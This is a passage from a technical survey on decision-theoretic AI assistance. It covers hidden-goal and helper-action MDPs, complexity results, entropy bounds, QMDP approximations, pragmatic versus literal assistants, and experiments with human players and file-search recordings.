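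In a single exchange, the human could also name the reply instead of the goal. In the tray example, three signals would be enough for any number of dishes, because the human could ask for tray A, B or C. This works only if the human knows which tray is best, and one reason to have an assistant may be that they don't.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) analyses a longer task in which the human's signal carries no penalty and the assistant understands it perfectly. At a random time, the human states the entire reward function in one turn. Until then, the human does nothing and the assistant learns nothing about the goal. Afterwards, the assistant faces an ordinary MDP.

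The wait is also an MDP if the human has the same chance p of speaking at every step. The assistant should act as if each state s were worth

R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*(s)],

where E averages over the possible goals and V*(s) is the most reward the assistant could still collect from s if it knew the goal. It should also discount the future by an extra factor of 1 − p per step. Suppose p is 0.2. Chopping all the vegetables now has an average reward of 0.5 and leaves an average best future worth 2, so it scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Washing them and leaving them whole has a reward of only 0.3 but leaves a future worth 4, so it scores 0.24 + 0.8 = 1.04. The assistant should keep its options open, as a restaurant does before its customers order. With a finite list of goals, a planner can find the optimal policy by solving one MDP per goal and then one more for the wait.

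### How much of this language provides

Turner and colleagues call their own model of the human "simplistic". They assume, without giving evidence, that people can state a complete reward function.

Language easily provides enough signals to name every dish. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word strings, and although most are nonsense, the rest far outnumber the dishes in any kitchen. But a complete reward function for the counter with 125 possible states is a list of 125 numbers, and a request like "soup" leaves most of them unspecified.

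A short request therefore also stands for several goals. If the assistant must act on a single request, deciding which goals each phrase should cover is the coverage problem again. Everyday words come with groupings that people already understand, so the partners don't have to search for a code, but those groupings may not suit the choices an assistant has to make.

Conversation helps because it allows more than one message about the same goal. Someone who can only nod or wave can still distinguish 2³ = 8 dishes with three gestures in a row. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model doesn't allow such sequences, because a new goal may arrive in every round and the assistant must reply after a single action. They leave long interactions with a fixed goal for future work.

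The model also gives the assistant no private information. If the assistant had looked in the fridge and the human hadn't, the human couldn't be sure which tray a nod would bring, so the value of an assistant policy would no longer be the reward from the best pair in a list. The proof that extra options have diminishing returns relies on that formula. Whether a similar guarantee holds when both partners have private information is an open question.

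## Is it easier to help a person who does not adapt to the assistant?

A single exchange was hard to plan because the planner had to choose the human's and the assistant's halves of a code together. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that once the human's half is fixed, the assistant's best replies are easy to find.

Over a longer task, a person who does not adapt to the assistant is, in the worst case, just as hard to plan for as one who does. Many people behave in this fixed way. Someone looking for a file, for example, clicks through the folders as usual, whatever the software predicts. Planning becomes manageable only with further assumptions about how the person behaves and how bad a wrong guess would be.

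### The hidden-goal MDP

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines a hidden-goal MDP as a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A₁, A₂, T, R, π, P_S, P_Θ⟩. P_S and P_Θ are the distributions of the starting state and the goal. The new element is π, the human's policy, which gives the probability π(a₁ | s, θ) that a human with goal θ takes action a₁ in state s. The assistant knows π. The human's choice depends only on the current state and the goal, and it doesn't have to be a good one. The human and the assistant take turns, and the assistant can usually choose to do nothing.

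If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP, in which each step consists of its action and the human's response. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a collection of |Θ| MDPs with the same states. The assistant faces one of them, chosen at random, and isn't told which.

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study collections of this kind. Because the hidden part never changes, the planner's uncertainty about it can't grow on average. They consider open-ended tasks, such as eventually reaching a target, and ask whether a planner can bring the chance of success as close to 1 as desired. Most such questions are undecidable for general POMDPs. For these collections, the question is PSPACE-complete, and it can be answered in polynomial time for any fixed number of environments.

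### Clauses as goals

Fern and colleagues prove that finding the highest expected reward in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a deterministic effect. (The horizon must be at most proportional to the length of the written problem.) The problem is in PSPACE because a hidden-goal MDP is a POMDP. The hardness proof resembles the one for assistance games. It starts from the same problem about true-or-false variables, written as a formula such as

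∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … ∃xₙ (C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₘ).

The symbol ∃ marks the variables the player chooses, and ∀ marks those that can turn out either way. As before, each clause is equally likely to be the goal, and the assistant sets the player's variables. This time the human sets the other variables by tossing a coin, whatever the goal is. The state records which variable comes next and whether the goal clause is true yet. At the end, the reward is 1 if the goal clause is true and 0 otherwise.

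If the formula is true, the assistant has a strategy that makes every clause true, so its expected reward is 1. If the formula is false, every strategy leaves some clause false for some coin tosses. That clause might be the goal, so the expected reward is less than 1.

The assistant can't avoid this by working out the goal and serving only that goal. It can see when the goal clause becomes true, but by then the reward is certain. Until then, it has to follow one strategy for all the goals that are still possible.

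Suppose the formula has two variables and two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂". The human tosses a coin for x₁, and the assistant gives x₂ the opposite value, which makes both clauses true. If the formula also has a third clause, "x₁ or not x₂", the assistant can make all three true when x₁ is true, but only two of them when x₁ is false. The best expected reward is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 5/6.

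Assistance games are also PSPACE-complete, so planning doesn't fall into an easier class when the person doesn't adapt to the assistant. But Fern and colleagues describe the hard cases as "quite pathological", because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. In ordinary tasks such as cooking, a person's choice of ingredients usually gives some evidence of what they want to make.

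### Deterministic worlds and random people

The theorem seems at first to conflict with an older result about deterministic POMDPs, where the effects of actions and the observations involve no chance, so only the starting state is uncertain. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) reports Littman's 1996 result that planning for a polynomial number of steps in such a POMDP is only NP-complete.

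Plans are short because, once a plan is fixed, each possible starting state produces exactly one sequence of observations. With 100 possible starting states, there are at most 100 different histories at any step, so a 20-step plan needs at most 2,000 entries. An algorithm can check a plan of that size quickly.

In Fern and colleagues' theorem, the effects of actions are deterministic but the human's choices are not. A human who tosses 20 coins can produce more than a million histories for a single goal. If the human's choices were also deterministic, the problem would be a deterministic POMDP and planning would be in NP. It would still be NP-hard, because the clause construction works when the human does nothing and the assistant sets every variable.

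*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2026) describes a similar divide for a planner that must do well in the worst of several possible environments. Planning is PSPACE-complete if each environment is an ordinary MDP, but if each is deterministic, it is NP-complete even when the planner sees only clues about the state.

### Offers that do no harm

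Fern and colleagues attribute the general model's difficulty to three possibilities it allows. The human may act so badly that their actions reveal little about the goal, the human may ignore useful help, and the assistant may make things worse. The helper-action MDP rules these out by assuming that the human is competent without help, always accepts useful help and loses nothing by ignoring a useless offer.

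The assistant has one offer for each human action. In state s, a human with goal θ has a set Π(s, θ) of acceptable actions. If the assistant offers one of these, the human takes it and the pair receives a reward of 1. Otherwise the human chooses an acceptable action in their usual way, and the reward is 0. An offer doesn't change the world, so the next state depends only on what the human does. The model has no other rewards, on the assumption that acceptable actions already serve the human's goal well.

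One example is a game in which a human walks through a grid of rooms and has to open a door at every step. The assistant can open one door in advance, which saves the human an action if it is the right door and does no harm otherwise. Another example is software that suggests shortcuts to folders.

The person would accept every offer from an assistant that knew the goal, so an assistant's regret relative to that one is the number of its offers that the person rejects.

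Finding the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete when the human does not adapt to the assistant. The proof uses the same formula, but chance events in the world set the variables that the human used to set. The human accepts every value the assistant proposes until the last one, which they accept only if the goal clause is true. An assistant that solves the formula therefore gets at most one more proposal accepted than an assistant that proposes values at random, so a nearly optimal policy is easy to find in these instances.

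### Every rejection halves the possibilities

Fern and colleagues analyse a short-sighted rule, which ignores what the assistant might learn from the human's response. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the human has done. At each step, for each action, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which that action is acceptable, then offers the action with the highest total.

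To see why this works well, let M be the total prior probability of the goals on the list. Let p be the probability of those for which the offered action is acceptable. Suppose the human rejects the offer and takes another action, which is acceptable for listed goals with total probability q. The assistant offered the action with the highest total, so q ≤ p. Two facts limit the goals that can stay on the list:

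- The human's action must be acceptable for them, so their total probability is at most q, and therefore at most p.
- The offered action must be unacceptable for them, or the human would have taken it, so their total probability is at most M − p.

Either p or M − p is at most M/2, so each rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. The list starts with a probability of 1, and after n rejections it has at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal θ always stays on the list, so P(θ) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, which means that

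n ≤ log₂(1/P(θ)).

Averaging over the goals gives a bound on the expected number of rejections:

E[n] ≤ Σ P(θ) log₂(1/P(θ)), summing over θ.

The right-hand side is the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits.

With eight equally likely goals, log₂ 8 = 3, so the human never rejects more than three offers and the expected number is at most 3. If four dishes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the human rejects at most one, two, three and three offers respectively. The expected number is at most

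½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75.

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the task. With eight goals and a thousand steps, at least 997 offers succeed. Even with a million equally likely goals, the human rejects at most 19 offers.

No other rule can do much better in general. Suppose a corridor forks repeatedly before reaching one of |Θ| equally likely rooms. At each of the log₂|Θ| forks, the human is equally likely to go either way, and so rejects the assistant's offer half the time. The expected number of rejections is therefore ½ log₂|Θ| for any rule, or 1.5 with eight rooms. Fern and colleagues leave open whether some rule can close the gap between this lower bound and the entropy.

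In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) find the entropy bound "satisfying" because telling the assistant the goal would require as much information. For the four dishes, the best series of yes-or-no questions also takes 1.75 questions on average. The assistant instead learns from the human's ordinary behaviour, so the human doesn't have to answer any questions.

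The assistant may not know the true goal distribution P. If it uses another distribution Q, the bound becomes

Σ P(θ) log₂(1/Q(θ)) = entropy of P + KL(P ‖ Q).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. Treating the four dishes as equally likely raises the bound from 1.75 to 2. Assigning P's four probabilities in reverse order raises it to 2.625. If Q gives zero probability to a dish the human sometimes wants, the bound is infinite.

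An assistant that knows nothing about P can treat all goals as equally likely. The human then rejects at most log₂|Θ| offers in every episode, whatever the true distribution.

### When the human has more than one good option

How hard it is to find the best policy depends on how many actions are acceptable for the same goal in the same state, and on whether the aim is to do well on average or in the worst case.

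| Acceptable actions per state and goal | World | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Can involve chance | Highest expected reward | Short-sighted rule is optimal |
| One | Deterministic | Lowest worst-case regret | In P |
| At most a constant k | Deterministic | Lowest worst-case regret | NP-complete |
| At most a constant k | Deterministic | Lowest expected regret | NP-hard |
| Any number | Can involve chance | Highest expected reward | PSPACE-complete |

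If only one action is acceptable, the human takes it whatever the assistant offers. The offer therefore doesn't affect what the assistant learns, so looking ahead has no benefit. The proof also assumes that each chance event in the world has the same probability under every goal. Otherwise those events would be evidence about the goal too, and the assistant should weight the listed goals by its updated belief instead of their prior probabilities.

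If several actions are acceptable to the human, the assistant's offer can determine which one the human takes, and some actions reveal the goal sooner than others. In Fern and Tadepalli's example from the door game, the human starts in a corner. The human rejects at most one offer under the best policy, whatever the goal, but may reject two if the assistant starts by opening the door on the right.

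When only one action is acceptable, a planner can find the lowest worst-case regret by drawing the routes to all the goals as a tree and computing its rank. The end of each route has rank 0. A fork's rank is the highest rank among its branches, plus 1 if two or more tie for it. The rank at the start of the tree is the lowest number of rejections the assistant can guarantee.

The assistant achieves this by always offering the branch with the highest rank. If no other branch ties with it, a human who rejects the offer moves to a branch that allows fewer further rejections. If there is a tie, the human can reject the offer and still have as many rejections available as if they had accepted. Eight rooms at the end of three successive forks have rank 3, but eight rooms that open one after another off a straight corridor have rank 1, because the assistant can keep offering "straight on" until the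 human turns off.

The policy with the best worst case may do badly on average. Suppose a human wants toast on nine mornings out of ten, and otherwise wants one of two equally likely omelettes that share a first step. If the assistant offers toast first, the human may reject two offers but rejects 0.15 on average. If it offers the shared omelette step first, the human never rejects more than one offer but rejects 0.95 on average.

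With up to k acceptable actions, the routes no longer form a simple tree, because the human's route depends on the offers, but a plan can still be fairly short. Each goal leads along a single path while the human accepts the offers, and each rejection splits that path into at most k paths. A good plan has at most log₂|Θ| rejections, so each goal leads to at most k^(log₂|Θ|) = |Θ|^(log₂ k) endings. With eight goals and k = 2, that is at most eight endings per goal and 64 in all. An algorithm can check a plan of this size in polynomial time, so the worst-case problem is in NP. Fern and colleagues conjecture that minimizing expected regret is also in NP.

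### Tests with people and folders

Fern and colleagues tested their approach in two games with human players and on recorded file searches. Their assistant kept a probability for each possible goal and chose the action with the best average value, assuming the goal was about to become known. It didn't use the short-sighted rule behind the entropy bound. It initially assumed that people mostly choose near-optimal actions.

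Twelve computer science graduate students played both games. In the door game, they had to fetch a resource, such as wood or gold, from a grid of 49 rooms. The program showed the goal to the player but not to the assistant. Each trial started in the middle of the grid.

The kitchen game had eight recipes and two shelves with three ingredients each. Players had to open the shelves, fetch ingredients, pour them into a bowl, and then mix and heat them. The assistant could take several actions in a row. The player couldn't ignore these actions, so the game was a hidden-goal MDP but not a helper-action MDP.

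Fern and colleagues compared two ways of estimating an action's value. One used a solution computed in advance from the default model of the human, and the other simulated the human finishing the task alone after the assistant's next action. In the door game, the simulations also used each player's behavior so far.

| Game | Estimate | Player actions without help | Player actions with help | Average saving |
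|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Computed in advance | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doors | Simulation | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Kitchen | Computed in advance | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Kitchen | Simulation | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

The savings are measured against an optimal player without help, so they may understate how much the assistant helped real players, who sometimes took longer routes. In the door game, an assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. The maximum is below 100% because the player always opened the first door. The real assistant achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on random guessing.

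Some players took the same route whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. In the kitchen, the version that used simulation did better partly because it acted sooner. The other version tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the rest.

Looking further ahead helped only a little. With simulated players in the door game, a three-step search raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but the time per decision rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. Even this gain may be overstated, because the search used the same model of the players as the simulation. In the kitchen, searching ahead made no significant difference.

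The folder test used 810 recorded requests to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and opened the top suggestion automatically. A simulated user accepted a suggestion whenever it shortened the route. With an existing system, which made a single prediction from previously used folders, the user needed an average of 1.37 clicks. Updating the suggestions after each click reduced the average to 1.34, considering every folder reduced it to 1.32, and doing both reduced it to 1.23.

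The standard Windows dialog took about 2.6 clicks, so most of the improvement came from the existing predictor. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that simpler, specially designed methods could solve all three problems. They present their model as a general framework that could reduce the work of designing each assistant separately.

### What the restrictions exclude

The entropy bound limits the number of wrong offers, so it is useful only if each wrong offer does little damage. Suppose each rejected offer also reduces the reward by c, perhaps because it distracts the human. The halving argument still holds, so with eight goals the total loss is at most 3 × (1 + c). If c is 3, this bound is 12, more than the total reward from perfect help in a ten-step task. Fern and Tadepalli cite Microsoft's "infamous Paperclip" as a system that fits the model, but it became infamous largely because its unwanted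 offers annoyed people.

If help can't be undone, no such calculation applies. An assistant that salts what was meant to be a dessert may ruin the whole meal with a single mistake. Fern and colleagues avoided this problem in the kitchen game by not letting the assistant pour ingredients, which can't be undone. Fern and Tadepalli argue that in many settings it is reasonable to let the human approve the assistant's actions. This limits the harm from mistakes, but the assistant can't act while the human is away.

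A human who does not adapt to the assistant also never teaches it. Fern and Tadepalli concede that it may be unrealistic to assume the human ignores the assistant, and suggest letting the two communicate and collaborate actively.

How much the partners lose without teaching depends on the task. In the office-supplies example, a human who always makes two of the more valuable item achieves an average total of 69 with the assistant's help. Making one of each when the values are nearly equal raises the average only to about 69.3. The loss is much larger in the tray example, where the assistant can serve all six dishes with signals but only four without them.

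## When can one human action reveal the goal?

Planning how to help would be much easier if the assistant were sure to learn the goal right after its next action. It would have to choose only that action under uncertainty, and the rest of the problem would be an ordinary MDP. A common approximation called QMDP assumes this even when it is false. The assumption is true in some assistance games because the human can reveal the goal with a single useful action.

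### Acting as if the answer were on its way

QMDP goes back to a 1995 paper by Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling. As *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) explains, it builds on the solution of the fully observable problem. For a hidden goal, the planner first solves one MDP per goal. This gives Q(s, a₂; θ), the expected reward if the assistant takes action a₂ now and then gives the best possible help with goal θ. The assistant picks the action with the highest average value:

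Q(s, b, a₂) = Σ b(θ) Q(s, a₂; θ), summing over θ.

Suppose an assistant is helping a human who is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich and gives no clues. Starting the right dish is worth 10 and starting the wrong one is worth 0. Waiting for a step loses 0.5, while asking a question loses 1 but reveals which dish the human wants. The best plan is to ask, which is worth 9. QMDP values starting either dish at 5, asking at 9 and waiting at 9.5, because it assumes that the assistant will learn the answer anyway. The assistant therefore waits, and it waits again at the next step because the calculation is the same. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) makes the general point that a planner of this kind has no reason to take an action whose only benefit is information.

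QMDP policies are optimal for some problems, although *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls them "inherently sub-optimal", which is true for POMDPs in general. The highest average is an upper bound on what any assistant can achieve, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes, so an assistant that reaches the bound is acting optimally. This happens if the goal becomes known after the next step whatever the assistant does, or if one course of action is best for every goal, as in the kitchen where bread and then meat suits both dishes.

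QMDP can also work well if the human keeps supplying information unprompted. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses it for a robot arm that people steer with a joystick, for example to spear a bite of food. Every push of the joystick is evidence of which bite the person wants. An assistant that waited until it was confident about one bite took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident, and helped only 31% of the time. The QMDP version moved towards several bites at once, and people finished faster and with less joystick input. The QMDP arm never moves just to see how the person will respond, which Javdani and colleagues consider an advantage because earlier work suggests that people find such moves frustrating.

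Steering people towards choices that reveal their goals can save steps, though. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) tested a robot that looks for states in which people with different goals would act differently. If the dish could be a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients and leaves the kale to the human, who reveals the dish by putting the kale in the bowl or the pan. The simulations used 30 overlapping recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average. The pair needed only 0.7 extra steps with this robot, compared with 11 with a robot that passively updated its belief and worked towards the most likely recipe. Some of this gap may be unrelated to gathering information, because the passive robot worked towards a single recipe, whereas QMDP averages over all of them.

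### Averaging over goals or betting on one

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, measured how much averaging over possible goals helps. Their assistant infers a simulated human's goal from the human's actions and spoken requests. They compared QMDP with an assistant that picks one goal at random, weighted by its beliefs, and does whatever is best for that goal. Both started from the same beliefs.

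In 30 of the problems, the human wanted one of four gems, often behind locked doors. In one, the assistant assigned the blue gem a higher probability than the green one. Opening door 2 was the quickest way to the blue gem but left the green one out of reach, while door 3 led to both. QMDP opened door 3, because saving a few steps doesn't make up for a sizeable chance of total failure. The sampling assistant opened door 2 in 66% of cases, because it considered only one gem at a time.

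Another 25 problems involved household tasks, such as laying a table. The second column of the table below gives the share of the assistant's choices that were right (precision), and the third gives the share of all the right choices that it made (recall).

| Problems and method | Choices that were right | Right choices made | Relative length of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gems, QMDP | 97% | 97% | 1.00 |
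| Gems, sampling | 91% | 91% | 1.09 |
| Household, QMDP | 87% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Household, sampling | 59% | 65% | 1.22 |

Sampling did better than QMDP in one gem problem, where the human's inefficient moves made the wrong goal look more likely. The QMDP assistant confidently pursued that goal, while the sampling assistant sometimes chose the right one by chance.

In these tests, the assistant stopped updating its belief after the human's request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also let it keep updating as the human acted. When it had only the human's actions as evidence, the share of its choices that were correct in the gem problems rose from 43% to 88%. QMDP benefited from this information even though it hadn't planned to get it.

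### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac apply the QMDP assumption to both partners and look for games in which the human's first action makes it true. At each step the human acts first, and the assistant sees the action before replying. The method uses four models, each of which responds to the one before:

1. A solitary human chooses the actions that would best achieve the goal without any help, and picks at random if several are equally good.
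2. A literal assistant assumes that the human is solitary, updates its belief accordingly and replies with the action that has the best average value.
3. A pedagogic human predicts the literal assistant's reply to each action and chooses the action that leads to the best result.
4. A pragmatic assistant assumes that the human is pedagogic and interprets the action in that light.

Only the pragmatic assistant actually operates, and it uses the other three models to interpret what it sees. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had earlier applied this kind of reasoning to assistance games, drawing on cognitive models of how people make decisions and think about other minds.

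### The block-building example

A human and an assistant are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more, either at the side or on top. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The pair scores 1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

Let b be the assistant's initial belief that the human wants the low shape. The human puts a block at the side. A solitary human who wants the low shape always does this, and one who wants the tall shape does it half the time. The literal assistant's new belief in the low shape is therefore

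b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because the belief can't go any higher even if the human is perfectly rational. If b is 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33. The literal assistant still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong structure. Starting on top wouldn't help the human either, because the assistant would then add a block at the side and complete the tall shape. If b is below 1/3, the pair builds the tall shape whatever the human does.

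There is a ceiling whenever the human's action is also a best action for some other goal. Suppose there are two goals, with k actions tied for best under the true goal and m tied for best under the other, including those same k. The ceiling is then mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

The pedagogic human takes the literal assistant's reply into account. If that assistant never made mistakes, both placements would still lead to the tall shape when b is 0.2, so the human would have no reason to prefer either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac break the tie by assuming that the literal assistant sometimes chooses the worse reply. With the probability of each reply proportional to exp(β × value) and β = 1, the human can expect these scores:

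| Human's goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the low shape should build at the side, because the assistant might then add another block there by mistake. A human who wants the tall shape should build on top, which makes the goal clear to the assistant. The pragmatic assistant works this out too, so it takes a block at the side to mean the low shape and a block on top to mean the tall one. The pair therefore always scores the maximum of 2.

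For their experiments, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated the assistants' beliefs in this example, without human participants. They varied the initial belief and the human's rationality, which is measured by a separate β. As the human became more rational, the literal assistant's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic assistant's approached certainty. For an initial belief of 0.2, their formulas give a pragmatic belief of 0.95 if the human's β is 10, 0.53 if it is 3 and only 0.31 if it is 1, so a fairly erratic human still gets the wrong shape.

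Another test started from a belief of only 0.01, for which the literal ceiling is about 0.02, and varied the imagined literal assistant's reliability. The pragmatic assistant could still become almost certain, but the human had to be much more rational if the literal assistant was either very reliable or close to random. A nearly random assistant hardly reacts to the human's block, so a human who wants the tall shape has little reason to prefer either placement. A very reliable one makes too few of the mistakes that broke the tie. With an initial belief of 0.2, raising the literal assistant's β from 1 to 10 makes the two placements differ in value by only about 0.0025 for either goal. A perfectly rational human would act on that difference, but a real person probably wouldn't notice it.

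### Action-separable games

The example belongs to a class of games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable. Let V*(s; θ) be the most the pair could earn from state s if the assistant also knew the goal, and let Q*(s, a₁, a₂; θ) be the most they could earn if they first took actions a₁ and a₂. Let B(θ) be the set of best actions for a pedagogic human with goal θ. A game is action-separable at state s and belief b if two conditions hold in the limit of perfect rationality:

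- **Separation:** for any two different goals θ and θ′, the sets B(θ) and B(θ′) have no action in common.
- **Zero cost:** for every goal θ and every action a₁ in B(θ), the highest value of Q*(s, a₁, a₂; θ) over the assistant's replies a₂ equals V*(s; θ).

The first condition means that each signal identifies one goal, and the second means that the human loses nothing by sending it. The theorem states that the pedagogic human and the pragmatic assistant are then an optimal pair for the whole remaining game, however long it is. The proof is short:

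1. By separation, the human's action leaves only one possible goal, so the assistant knows the goal before it replies.
2. By zero cost, the pair can still earn V*(s; θ), and from then on they act as a pair that both know the goal.
3. No pair of policies can earn more than V*(s; θ) for any goal, so this pair is optimal. Since the partners share one reward, neither can gain by changing their own policy, so the pair is also an equilibrium.

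One round of best responses is therefore enough. The human responds to the literal assistant, the pragmatic assistant responds to that human, and further rounds can't improve the result. The QMDP assumption is exact here because the goal is known for all later steps.

An algorithm can check both conditions and find the signals in time proportional to |Θ| × |A₁| × |A₂|. With four goals and three actions for each partner, that is 36 combinations. The planner must also solve an MDP for each goal, which can be slow if the world has many states, but it never has to plan over beliefs.

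### How many actions for how many goals?

One human action can reveal the goal only if there are at least as many actions as goals. To do so without wasting a step, each goal must have its own action that is also a perfect first move towards it. The kitchen's four actions could distinguish at most four dishes, and only three if doing nothing is ruled out because it wastes a step. The 30 recipes used by Ghose and colleagues would need 30 different first moves, but many of them start the same way. Even their robot, which steered the human towards choices that would reveal the recipe, typically made its last wrong guess about halfway through the meal.

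If the human has fewer actions than there are goals, some goals have to share a signal, and finding a good code becomes a problem again. The class therefore excludes the games used in the hardness proofs. In the PSPACE-hardness construction for assistance games, for example, the human can only pass or make a claim, however many clauses there are.

Several steps could separate more goals than one step can. With three actions available at each step, two steps allow nine sequences, and the remaining goals may become separable once the human has ruled some out. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case where one action fits several goals.

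Even with enough actions to give each goal its own, the human's choice may not reveal the goal. The pedagogic human picks the best action for each goal independently, and *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that such choices may fail to distinguish all the possibilities. In the lava example, taking a different route for each goal would reveal the goal perfectly and leave the human no worse off. But a solitary human picks a route at random, so the literal assistant learns nothing from the choice, and the pedagogic human then has no reason to prefer either route. In the block example, the literal assistant can learn from the choice because putting a block on top is a mistake for one of the goals.

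The theorem also doesn't cover signals that require the human to give up some reward. In the office-supplies example, a human who valued staples slightly more than paperclips gave up 0.02 by making one of each, and this was still the best choice.

### If the human isn't signalling

The pragmatic assistant can go wrong if the human is actually solitary. Suppose again that the initial belief in the low shape is 0.2, and that one human in five does want it. The pair builds the right shape this often:

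| | Pedagogic human | Solitary human |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic assistant | 100% | 60% |
| Literal assistant | 80% | 80% |

The literal assistant always ends up with the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic assistant fails when a solitary human wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side, as 40% of solitary humans do. The pragmatic assistant therefore does better overall only if more than half of the humans are pedagogic.

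Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that every game with a shared reward has this ranking, apart from possible ties. From best to worst, the pairs are:

1. pragmatic assistant and pedagogic human;
2. literal assistant and pedagogic human;
3. literal assistant and solitary human;
4. pragmatic assistant and solitary human.

A pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic human, so this pair does at least as well as a pedagogic human with a literal assistant. That second pair does at least as well as a solitary human with a literal assistant, because the pedagogic human's policy improves on the solitary one when the assistant is literal. A literal assistant is the best response to a solitary human, so this third pair does at least as well as a solitary human with a pragmatic assistant. If the designer doesn't know which kind of human to expect, a literal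 assistant is therefore the safer choice, because its worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic assistant's.

Milli and Dragan tested this on recordings of 60 people moving through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. The assistant had to infer which of eight reward functions each person had. As predicted, it did worse when it treated ordinary players as teachers than when it treated teachers as ordinary players. Even with people who were trying to teach, the assistant that assumed ordinary play was slightly more accurate, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. In a study by Malik and colleagues, by contrast, participants did better with an assistant that expected them to teach.

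Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more readily to human cues, whether or not its model of the human is accurate, and so gives people more control over the outcome. This is true in the block example, where nobody can get the low shape with a literal assistant and a low enough initial belief, but the human can get either shape with a pragmatic one by placing the right block. But this control is useful only to people who know what each placement leads to. Someone who wants the tall shape and doesn't know the code will get the low one half the time. They might learn the code after seeing the wrong shape once or twice, but this hasn't been tested.

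## What do the assumptions leave out about real people?

People often pick an ingredient out of habit, and an assistant that treats every choice as a deliberate signal will misunderstand them. The planning methods avoid this problem by assuming that the human carries out an agreed plan, or at least follows a rule the assistant knows. They also assume that both partners start with the same beliefs, and that the human has a goal, knows it and keeps it.

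### People who don't follow the plan

Planning for an assistance game produces one policy for the human and one for the assistant, and each may be useless without the other. In Malik and colleagues' optimal plan for the two-dish kitchen, the assistant starts with meat. A human who wants soup then prepares a tomato, while a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting doesn't delay the sandwich, since the partners can prepare four units in two steps and a sandwich needs only three. It also shows the assistant that the human doesn't want soup. But a person who hasn't worked out this convention might prepare bread, which suits both dishes.

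Malik and colleagues simulated such mismatches in a cooking task with three ingredients and four recipes. The simulated humans either taught the assistant through their choices or acted as if they were alone, and each group included some who were rational and some who made mistakes. The table shows how often the human and assistant made the right dish, depending on which kind of human the assistant expected.

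| Actual human | Expects rational teacher | Expects error-prone teacher | Expects rational non-teacher | Expects error-prone non-teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Error-prone teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Rational non-teacher | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Error-prone non-teacher | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

The human's behaviour mattered much more than the assistant's expectations. Humans who taught succeeded over 90% of the time on average, and did just as well with an assistant that expected a rational non-teacher. Small differences in the table may be due to chance or imperfect planning. For example, an assistant with the right model of the human should in theory do at least as well as any other, but when the human was a rational non-teacher, the assistant that expected this scored 70% and the one that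 expected a teacher scored 74%.

Real people do teach, but not consistently. In the first experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 59 people moved across a grid with three possible destinations. Some only had to reach the right one, while others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the destinations, one route made it clearer than the others where the person was heading. People who were teaching took that route 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for the rest. Teachers thus often missed the clearer route, which people who weren't teaching often took anyway.

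Milli and Dragan used recordings from the second experiment to compare literal and pragmatic assistants. People who were teaching made detours through several colours of safe tile and sometimes walked in loops. Milli and Dragan found that the non-teaching model fitted better for 90% of the people acting only for themselves, but the teaching model fitted better for only 70% of those asked to teach.

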